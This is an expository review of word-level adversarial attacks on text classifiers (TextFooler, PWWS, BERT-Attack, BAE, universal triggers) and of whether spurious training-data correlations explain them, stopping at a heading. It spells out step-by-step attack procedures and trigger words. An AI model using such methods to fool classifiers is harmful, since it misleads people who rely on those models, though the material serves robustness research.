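# Spurious signals in training data as an explanation of why language models fail under word-level attacks

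## What word-level attacks and spurious signals are

In a word-level attack, an attacker searches for a few word replacements or insertions that make a language model answer wrongly without changing the right answer for a human reader. Many of these attacks target text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories, and they often succeed. One possible explanation is that the model learned to rely on spurious signals, words that occur with a particular answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The attack would then succeed by changing those words.

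The question is still relevant to newer and larger models. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts unrelated to the task can steer language models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) towards a range of behaviours.

### Classifiers and the search for a wrong answer

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. The model computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels in the training data, a collection of labeled texts. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a test set, which usually comes from the same source as the training data. One standard collection of single-sentence film reviews has about 9,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing.

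Another common task in this literature is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The best-known dataset for this task, SNLI, has 570,000 sentence pairs.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds attacks from interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints on the result, and a method for searching through the possibilities. In its example, a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" makes the classifier label it negative with 100% confidence. The goal here was a wrong label, the allowed change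 was to replace a word with one close in meaning, and the constraint was that the sentence should keep its meaning. Attacks that make only replacements of this kind are called synonym substitution.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the requirements as two conditions. If F is the classifier, X the original text and X′ the changed one, the attack succeeds when

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

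where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, spelled out how large the search is. Each replaceable position in the text has its own set of candidate words, including the original, and the number of possible texts is the product of the sizes of those sets. A review with ten replaceable words and five candidates for each has 5¹⁰ variants, nearly ten million. The attacker needs only one that fails.

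The similarity condition matters more for text than for images. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that nobody sees a difference, but TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that two texts are never indistinguishable unless they are identical. Attacks on text therefore aim to keep the meaning the same, and they usually rely on another model to check this, which can make mistakes. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four common replacement methods produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Jin and colleagues asked people to label the changed sentences, and for 92% of the film reviews in their sample, the human label matched the label for the original.

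Two numbers summarise how an attack went, and they are easy to confuse. The TextAttack documentation works through a case with 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 of them correctly before any attack, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack found a misclassified version for 128 of those 157, so the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack breaks, was 81.5%. The other 29 held out, which puts accuracy under attack, the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right afterwards, at 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. (That particular attack altered letters inside words, but the arithmetic is the same for whole words.)

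### Spurious signals

A spurious signal is a feature of the text that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. If the feature is a single word, it is called a spurious word. Researchers often use the term more loosely. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) found that some researchers define spurious features as ones that do not causally affect the label, while others refer to prediction rules that work for most examples but fail in general. The two definitions cover different things, as negation shows.

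*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced one source of spurious signals to how SNLI was made. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to go with it. If the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, a quick way to contradict it is to write that she is *not* taking money for any of them. Enough workers used negation like this that "not" became a clue to the label. A simple classifier could do well on the dataset without seeing the premises. A spurious signal left by the method of collection is called a dataset artifact. This one has lasted, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top clues to contradiction for a model that reads only the hypothesis.

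Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argued that the term "spurious" covers two different situations. In the first, the word is irrelevant to the label. The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is still positive if another director's name replaces Spielberg's. In the second, the word is necessary for finding the label but not sufficient. Their example is the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", paired with a premise in which the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. Nobody can tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise without knowing whether "not" is there, but many sentences with "not" in them contradict nothing.

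Joshi and colleagues made this exact with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* takes a text that contains the word and has label y. It is the probability that the right label would change if some other word that fits the context stood in its place.
- The *probability of sufficiency* takes a text that lacks the word and has a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would make y the right label.

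Both probabilities depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency, while a negation word is high on necessity but low on sufficiency. They concede that the definition is strict, because context can change the effect of almost any word and nearly every word would therefore be spurious to some degree.

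For attacks, necessity is the probability that matters. An attacker can swap a director's name because the right answer doesn't change. Replacing "not" with "also" will probably change the right answer, and if it does, a model that changes its answer has made no mistake. Even an ideal reader depends on "not", but doesn't call every sentence containing it a contradiction. The correlation in SNLI comes partly from what negation means and partly from the crowd workers' habit, and counting how often the word appears with the label cannot separate the two.

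### The explanation as an argument

With these terms in place, the explanation comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data contain correlations between words and labels that are not part of the task.
2. Training rewards a model for using them.
3. Human readers ignore them.
4. So an attacker can change such words, and with them the model's answer, without changing the right answer.

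Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) make almost the same argument in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. In their hypothetical example, professional film reviewers use more jargon than amateurs and are also harsher. Jargon would then be correlated with negative labels without making a review negative, because both depend on who is writing. An attacker who rewrites a favourable review with more jargon might make the model classify it as negative.

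Correlations can also arise by chance. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, pointed out that a language has many words and a dataset has a limited number of texts, so some words will appear more often under one label by luck. Suppose "definitely" occurs more often in positive reviews and "certainly" does not. Changing every "certainly" in a negative review to "definitely" then keeps the meaning the same but raises the model's score for "positive".

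Training reduces a model's error on the labelled examples, and relying on any word that helps predict the label reduces that error, whatever the reason for the correlation. The test set doesn't expose this reliance, since it comes from the same source and contains the same correlations. Zhao and colleagues add that some of these features are easier for a model to extract than the ones that decide the label. How much a model relies on them varies. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that models such as BERT resist a spurious pattern better than earlier models when the training data include some examples that contradict it, but still rely on it when there are too few such examples.

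The premise about human readers has the weakest support. Zhao and colleagues base it on psychological research suggesting that people are more sensitive to causes than to statistical correlations. The premise is plausible for a director's name but less obvious for a rare or slightly wrong synonym, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which human raters disagreed considerably about the right label for texts that an attack had altered.

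### Four predictions

If the argument is right, certain things should turn up in experiments, and these are what to judge it by.

- **Attack words correlate with the target label in the training data.** When an attack pushes a review from positive to negative, the words it puts in should be more typical of negative training reviews than the words it takes out. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent.
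- **Words picked from data statistics alone work as attacks.** Somebody who has the training data and has never touched the model should be able to count words, choose the most lopsided ones and fool the model with them.
- **Attacks transfer between models trained on the same data.** Transfer means that an attack built against one model also fools another. Two models that learned from the same correlations should share the weakness.
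- **Removing the correlations weakens the attacks.** Researchers can rebalance the data or change the training so that a model stops using spurious signals, which is known as debiasing. Attacks on the resulting model should then fail more often.

There is early evidence for the first two. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that the words their attack inserted into SNLI hypotheses ranked high on PMI, and that high-PMI words chosen without running an attack also worked. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, cut a contract-checking model's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to around 60% with words chosen by counting. The problem with negation applies here too, because "nobody" was among the strongest words on SNLI, and a word like that may change what the hypothesis means.

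Transfer is a weaker test than it looks. In the experiments of Kuleshov and colleagues on restaurant and business reviews, altered texts lowered the accuracy of the model they were built against to between 33% and 50%, while other models stayed between 78% and 91% on the same texts. The models evidently share some of the weakness, but much of it is specific to the model attacked. Models could also share a weakness for reasons unrelated to spurious words, such as the oddness of the altered text.

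Removing the correlations comes closest to a proper experiment because it changes the supposed cause to see whether the effect changes, but it has to be done on the right words. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the data made a model about equally accurate with and without an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had planted. Large differences remained for the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis, a feature that the answer does depend on.

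### Success is not yet a cause

"Attacks succeed" and "spurious signals are the cause" are separate claims, but evidence for the first is often taken as evidence for the second. In the "spotless" example, the word may have appeared mostly in negative training reviews, or it may have appeared so rarely that the model never learned what it means when applied to acting. Either could produce the same flipped label, so the flip alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

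Wallace and colleagues ran into this gap when they moved from SNLI to SQuAD, a dataset in which the model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. They added a short string of words containing a false answer to each paragraph, and one model returned that false answer to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. When they built the strings from high-PMI words instead, the best of twenty did only slightly better than the false answer by itself, so single words explained little of the attack's success. But when they cut each question down to its question word, the attack worked every time on "who", "when" and "where", apparently because the model picked any phrase of the right type, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". This may well be a spurious signal, but a table of word counts would miss it because it isn't tied to a particular word.

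Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require spurious signals. On long film reviews, attacks broke a BERT classifier more than 89.7% of the time by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet when Yang and colleagues made random substitutions from the same candidate lists, the classifier kept the right answer with a probability above 0.9 for more than 90% of the reviews. Failures exist but are rare, and Yang and colleagues conclude that some may be ordinary errors of generalisation, which any imperfect model makes on some normal texts. A search through millions of variants will find such errors whether or not a spurious word causes them.

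## The attacks on text classifiers, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built most of the attacks that the spurious-signal explanation is meant to account for. Their papers show that the attacks work, but few suggest why, and even fewer test a suggested reason.

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published an early attack that used word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They calculated which shift in a word's vector would change the model's output, then replaced the word with the one whose vector was nearest to the shifted vector. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues objected that this produced incoherent text because the method did nothing to preserve meaning or grammar. Later attacks were designed to fool models while keeping the text readable.

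### How TextFooler works

Jin and colleagues named their attack TextFooler, and later researchers often compared their own attacks with it. The attacker can't see the inside of the model or its training data, but can submit texts and read the score that the model gives each label. The attack has four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the score for the right label falls. If F_Y(X) is the score for the full text and F_Y(X∖w) is the score without the word w, the importance of the word is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w). When the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Leave out function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would ruin the grammar.
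2. Take the most important word and find its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Keep the neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence, and use a separate model to score how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. Discard those that score below a threshold.
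4. If any remaining word flips the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise, make the replacement that lowers the right label's score most and go on to the next word in the ranking.

A negative film review in the TextFooler paper says that the characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labeled the review positive.

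On single-sentence film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 15% of the words. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Older models did even worse. One was a convolutional network, which reads a text through short windows of neighbouring words. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, the attack cut its accuracy from 89.2% to zero by changing only 3.5% of the words.

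Jin and colleagues also tested whether the ranking in the first step matters by choosing the words to replace at random, changing the same proportion of them and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on the single-sentence reviews, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked, and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%. So the attack depends heavily on finding the words that the model relies on, but those words aren't necessarily spurious. Deleting "contrived" from a negative review should lower the score for "negative" even in a model that interprets the review correctly, and the ranking can't distinguish such a word from one that merely correlates with the label.

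### Other sources of replacement words

Alzantot and colleagues had used the same kind of synonym vectors a year earlier, with a different search. Their genetic algorithm starts with 60 altered copies of the text, each with one word replaced. For each replacement, it takes up to eight near neighbours of a word, keeps the four that fit the context best according to a language model, and picks the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. The copies that come closest to fooling the classifier are the most likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents and then receives another replacement. The algorithm runs for up to 20 generations and can change at most 20% of the words in a film review or 25% in an SNLI hypothesis. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews, compared with 52% for repeatedly making the best single replacement without a population.

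Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words. Their attack, PWWS, first finds the best synonym for every word and then decides which words to replace first. The priority of word i is

H_i = φ(S)_i · ΔP_i,

where S_i is the fall in the right label's probability when an unknown word stands in place of word i, φ rescales these falls so that they sum to one, and ΔP_i is the fall that the best synonym causes. A word therefore ranks high if the model relies on it and a damaging synonym exists.

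When a word is a named entity, such as a person or place, PWWS also considers replacing it with the most frequent name of the same type that never appears in texts with the correct label. The attack therefore chooses these names partly by their correlation with the label, although Ren and colleagues present this step only as a way to find a similar name.

In 2020 two teams used masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks and can suggest words that suit a particular sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to attack classifiers built on BERT. It leaves the original word visible when generating alternatives, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

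*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) does hide the word, and also lets the attack insert new words next to that word. It then filters the suggestions by sentence similarity. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% with replacements alone, to 32.1% with insertions alone, and to 19.2% when the attack could do both at the same position.

The table gives one film-review result and one other result for each attack. Percentages with an arrow are accuracy before and under attack.

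| Attack | Source of new words | Film reviews | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym-tuned word vectors | BERT, IMDB: 90.9% → 13.6% | BERT, SNLI: 89.4% → 4.0% |
| Genetic attack | Synonym-tuned vectors and a language model | Recurrent network, IMDB: 97% success rate | Small neural network, SNLI: 70% success rate |
| PWWS | WordNet, plus names chosen by class | Recurrent network, IMDB: 84.9% → 2.0% | Convolutional network, news topics: 90.6% → 56.7% |
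| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions | BERT, IMDB: 90.9% → 11.4% | BERT, MultiNLI (inference on varied texts): 85.1% → 7.9% |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions, replaced and inserted | BERT, single sentences: 85.3% → 19.2% | BERT, question types: 97.6% → 20.2% |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the teams set different limits on acceptable changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tightened TextFooler's limits on changes to meaning and grammar until they matched human judgement, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that the genetic search did better than TextFooler's search under the same limits, although Jin and colleagues had reported the opposite.

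### What the attack papers say about the cause

Three of the five papers do not explain why the models fail. Alzantot and colleagues call for more robust models. Ren and colleagues conclude that their work "shows the vulnerability of NLP models using neural networks", and Garg and Ramakrishnan reach much the same conclusion.

Jin and colleagues come closer to this explanation in one remark, where they observe that only some keywords strongly influence the prediction. They say this echoes a 2019 finding by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao that "BERT attends to the statistical cues of some words". The evidence for that finding is Niven and Kao's, and TextFooler's own ranking of words can't confirm it.

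Li and colleagues noticed that attacks on long reviews need to change very few words. They concluded that the model tends to "make judgments by only a few words in a sequence", which they say is unlike how people judge. This claim is about how few words the model relies on. Those words might be "terrible" and "boring", in which case the model uses too little of the review but doesn't rely on anything irrelevant.

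Their control experiment complicates the claim. On MultiNLI, replacing the most important words first reduced accuracy to 7.9%. Starting with the least important words still reduced it to 27.2%, though with more words changed. If the model were vulnerable only through the few words it relied on, changing the others should have lowered accuracy far less. The words the attack inserts must therefore matter as well as the ones it removes. The inserted words could cause errors because they carry spurious signals, but also because they are unusual or change the text's meaning.

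Garg and Ramakrishnan found that replacements suggested by BERT nearly always did more damage than TextFooler's synonyms against the two older types of network. Against BERT itself, TextFooler did more damage on six of the seven datasets. They attribute this to the shared origin of the attacking model and the classifier, since words that BERT suggests may not change the classifier's internal representation very much, but they didn't test the idea. If they're right, how well a replacement fits the model's predictions affects how much harm it does, whatever label it correlates with.

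Several teams also retrained their models on the altered texts, with mixed results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training set. The new model classified almost all of those reviews correctly but was no harder to attack on the test set. Li and colleagues raised accuracy under attack on MultiNLI from 7.9% to 23.1%. Such retraining can weaken a false link between a word and a label, but it also exposes the model to odd synonyms, so an improvement doesn't favour either explanation of why the attacks work.

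None of the five teams checked whether the successful words were associated with the new label in the training data. Wallace and colleagues did check this for their universal triggers, so their paper is better evidence about the cause than the more famous attacks.

### A distracting sentence

Two other papers from the period were designed to show what a model relies on. In the first, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a final sentence to each paragraph from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. The sentence resembled the question but didn't answer it.

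To make the sentence, they first changed the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names with similar names, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. They then picked a false answer of the same type as the true one and used rules to turn the changed question and false answer into a statement. Finally, crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the attack tried the remaining sentences and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

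Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. On the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were phrases taken from the added sentence. A version of the attack that picked one of the sentences at random, without querying the model, did nearly as much damage. People's scores on that version fell from 92.6% to 89.2%.

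Jia and Liang do attribute the failures to a superficial cue, the overlap in wording between the question and a sentence. They write that "standard evaluation is overly lenient on models that rely on superficial cues". Their error analysis supports this explanation. Of the questions that one model still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it no longer answered correctly. Correct answers to short questions also survived the attack more often. Changing one word of a short question can leave the added sentence with little in common with it, whereas a sentence made from a long question still shares most of its words.

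This is good evidence that the models relied on a shortcut, but the shortcut was word overlap between two texts, not a spurious word, and overlap often does help to find the answer. The fault is also the opposite of the one that synonym substitution exposes. Jia and Liang call their models "overly stable" because the models treat a sentence about NBC as if it answered a question about ABC, whereas a classifier that changes its answer when "totally" becomes "fully" is too sensitive. Both faults could come from matching surface patterns, but showing one doesn't establish the other.

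When Jia and Liang retrained a model on paragraphs with added sentences, its score under the original attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used a different set of false answers, and the score fell to 39.2%, hardly better than the 34.3% of a model without the extra training. The extra training data had apparently introduced a new spurious signal, which taught the model to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

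### Words removed until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did the reverse of an attack. They kept removing the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. To find the shortest text that still gave the same answer, they followed up to five orders of removal at once.

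Usually only one or two words remained. For a SQuAD question about what Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on, the model gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. On SNLI, the shortened hypotheses averaged 1.5 words.

People couldn't do the same. When they saw only the remnants, their score on SQuAD fell from 80.6% to 31.7%, and their accuracy on SNLI pairs labelled as entailment fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. Their accuracy on contradictions fell less, from 76.2% to 60.6%. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a remnant and the same number of words picked at random from the input, they chose each about equally often on most of the tasks.

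Feng and colleagues attribute this behaviour "primarily to the lack of accurate uncertainty estimates in neural models". Training rewards a model for being confident about normal texts but does not teach it to be unsure about nonsense, so it gives a confident answer to "did" as well. Spurious words could also explain why the model predicts "contradiction" from "dancing" alone, since it may have learned the word as a clue from the data. They considered this explanation but did not give it as the main cause. They mention the dataset artifacts in SNLI but treat them as a separate problem.

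They also tested a remedy. They trained the models further to keep their accuracy on normal texts while becoming as unsure as possible about the remnants, which amounts to maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum rewards the model for giving normal texts x the right label y. In the second, x̃ is a remnant and H is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. λ sets the balance between the two sums. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed. The average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people found the new remnants easier to answer. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have these effects.

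This supports the uncertainty explanation, since changing the supposed cause changed the result, but it doesn't rule out spurious signals. Feng and colleagues fed 150 SNLI remnants to a model with a different design, and it gave the same answer as the first model 81.3% of the time. If the first model's answers to nonsense were arbitrary, the two should agree less often. Two models trained on the same data may well have learned the same associations between single words and labels. Poor uncertainty estimates would then explain why the predictions based on those associations are so confident.

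### Why a flipped label doesn't reveal its cause

Li and colleagues' examples could have different causes. In a negative film review, changing "story" to "plot" made BERT classify the review as positive. Both words are common in reviews, so a chance association between "plot" and positive reviews is a reasonable guess. In a positive review, changing "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it" flipped the label to negative. "Inordinately" is rare, so unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

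The third example pairs a premise from MultiNLI, "Some rooms have balconies", with the hypothesis that all of them do. The attack changed "some" to "many", and the model's answer went from "contradiction" to "neutral". This counts towards the success rate as much as the other two examples, although "some" and "many" differ in meaning and a careful reader might change their answer too.

In one PWWS example, a spurious signal and a change in meaning are hard to separate as causes of the changed prediction. A hostile IMDB review includes the line "i gave this movie 1/10". The attack changed the rating to "7", apparently through its rule for names and numbers, and a convolutional network went from 83% confident that the review was negative to 90% confident that it was positive. If the rule did supply the 7, then by construction "7" never appeared as such an entity in a negative review, so it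 is correlated with the label. The substitution also changes what the reviewer says, although the rest of the review is still scathing.

Unfamiliar words can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the attack doesn't search for the most effective replacements. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues replaced words with randomly chosen WordNet synonyms until the predicted label changed. This lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 45.4%, with about 22% of the words replaced. In one review, "story" became "taradiddle" and "sleep" became "quietus". A model trained on 25,000 film reviews has probably seen "taradiddle" rarely or never.

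Evidence from the transfer of attacks between models is also ambiguous. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and gave them to two others, which still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. On SNLI, accuracy was only 49% to 68%, meaning that more of the attacks transferred. Li and colleagues found a similar gap, with accuracy of 71% to 87% on IMDB and 43% to 60% on MultiNLI. If spurious signals explain the attacks, we would expect more transfer on inference tasks, given the artifacts that crowd workers left in SNLI.

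But these are also the tasks on which a small change is most likely to alter the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis in which "kid" becomes "girl". The premise no longer settles whether the hypothesis is true, so the correct label is now "neutral". In the human checks of BERT-Attack, people's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI but only from 91% to 85% on IMDB. If the right answer has changed and the scoring still uses the old one, every model that reads the text correctly will be marked wrong, and the attack will appear to transfer between models.

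Researchers sometimes lose this distinction when they cite the work. Garg and Ramakrishnan list Feng and colleagues among the early attacks that add or delete words, although Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the model's answer the same. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, cite both the distracting sentences and the genetic attack as signs that models are "surprisingly brittle". That description is accurate, but it covers two opposite faults and does not identify the source of either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) is more careful, crediting Alzantot and colleagues with exposing the weakness and Zhao and colleagues with proposing that spurious associations cause it.

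*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) describes an attack that bears more directly on the cause, because it chooses words by how strongly they correlate with each class. It replaces words that support the right label with similar but less strongly correlated ones, such as "entertaining" with "humorous", and inserts unrelated words that correlate with another label. Only the insertions test the spurious-signal explanation. "Entertaining" is a legitimate reason to call a review positive, so a model that becomes less confident without it may be behaving correctly. Researchers would therefore have to run the two kinds of change separately before counting a success as evidence.

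## Tracing attack words to the training data, 2018 to 2022

From 2018 on, several teams compared the words that fool a model with the word counts in its training data, which the designers of the early attacks had not done. Most of this work uses SNLI, where the attack words closely match the lopsided counts. The match is looser for contracts and poor for question answering.

### What the hypothesis gives away

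In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. The classifier treated each hypothesis as an unordered collection of words and neighbouring word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, even though the labels describe how a hypothesis relates to its premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

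The clues come from shortcuts the crowd workers took. Someone who is "sleeping" can't be doing whatever the premise describes, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. Many of the premises described photographs of dogs, which probably explains why "cat" became a clue to contradiction. To write an entailed hypothesis, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "instrument". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors". The length of a hypothesis is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

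To test whether models use these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong, then tested three models that read both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on the clues, although pairs without an obvious clue may also be harder for other reasons.

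Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a more direct test. They took pairs whose answer can be guessed from the hypothesis alone and edited the premise so that the right answer changed. They found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still used the premise and could override a strong clue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that some models do rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data. So the 67% measures how much a model could get from clues in the hypothesis, and a model given both sentences may rely on them less.

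### Computing PMI

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ].

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and 60 of them contain "sleeping". If the word were independent of the label, about 20 of those 60 would be contradictions. If 48 are, then p(word, label) is 48/3,000 = 0.016, p(word) is 60/3,000 = 0.02 and p(label) is 1/3. Dividing p(word, label) by the product of p(word) and p(label) gives 2.4, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the PMI, 0.88. A PMI of zero would mean that the word and the label are independent, and a negative PMI would mean that they occur together less often than expected by chance.

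Rare words cause trouble here. If "zebra" occurs once, in a contradiction, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is 1.10, higher than for "sleeping" on the strength of one sentence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. If the other 12 uses of "sleeping" are split evenly, its counts go from 48, 6 and 6 to 148, 106 and 106, and its PMI falls to 0.21. The PMI of "zebra" falls to about 0.01. (Researchers later replaced PMI with a significance test.)

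Even with this correction, the top words are uncommon. None of the five strongest clues to contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses, and the strongest appears in only 0.1%. A word this rare contributes very little to a model's accuracy on the test set, but an attacker can put it into every text.

### One word for every hypothesis

TextFooler and its relatives search for new replacements for each text. Wallace and colleagues looked for a universal trigger instead, a fixed word or string that pushes any text towards a chosen label. They wanted the trigger t that minimises the average of

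L(ỹ, f(t; x))

over many texts x, where ỹ is the label the attacker wants, f(t; x) is the model's output when t stands in front of the text, and L is the loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more confident in ỹ. Trying every word on every text would be slow, so they used the model's gradients as a guide:

1. Put "the" in front of each hypothesis in a batch of examples that share the same right answer.
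2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the inserted word's vector. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the loss fastest.
3. For each word in the vocabulary, estimate how the loss would change if that word replaced the current one. With e as the current word's vector and e′ as the new one's, the estimate is (e′ − e) · ∇L.
4. Test the 40 most promising words on the batch, keep the best one, and repeat with further batches.

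This search requires access to a model's internals. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two inference models, ESIM and DA, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. DA-ELMo has the same design as DA but uses word vectors that depend on the context. The table gives test accuracy before and after inserting one word.

| Right answer | Inserted word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in the search) |
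|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no insertion) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | (no insertion) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | (no insertion) | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The words also push the models toward particular wrong labels. With "nobody" in front, DA labeled 99.4% of the entailment pairs as contradictions, and with "championship" it labeled 98.4% of them as neutral. Confusion caused by a stray word would not explain why the wrong label depends so closely on which word was added.

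Wallace and colleagues then looked up the PMI of ten triggers for each target label. All ten contradiction triggers ranked above the 97th percentile of SNLI's vocabulary for that label, and eight of the ten neutral triggers ranked above the 98th. The entailment triggers hardly worked as attacks, and their ranks varied widely, with "conspicuous" at the 22nd percentile and "environments" at the 31st. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models associate entailment with a high overlap in words between premise and hypothesis, which a fixed word can't increase. If so, the models rely on a different spurious signal for entailment, which this attack can't exploit.

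The percentiles probably make the associations look stronger than they are. Adding 100 to each count leaves most rare words with scores close to zero, so a common word with only a weak association can rank near the top. For example, "not", a familiar clue to contradiction, ranks at the 95.6th percentile for entailment.

Wallace and colleagues got better evidence by skipping the search for attack words. They took words from the top of the PMI list for contradiction and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

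### Words that change the right answer

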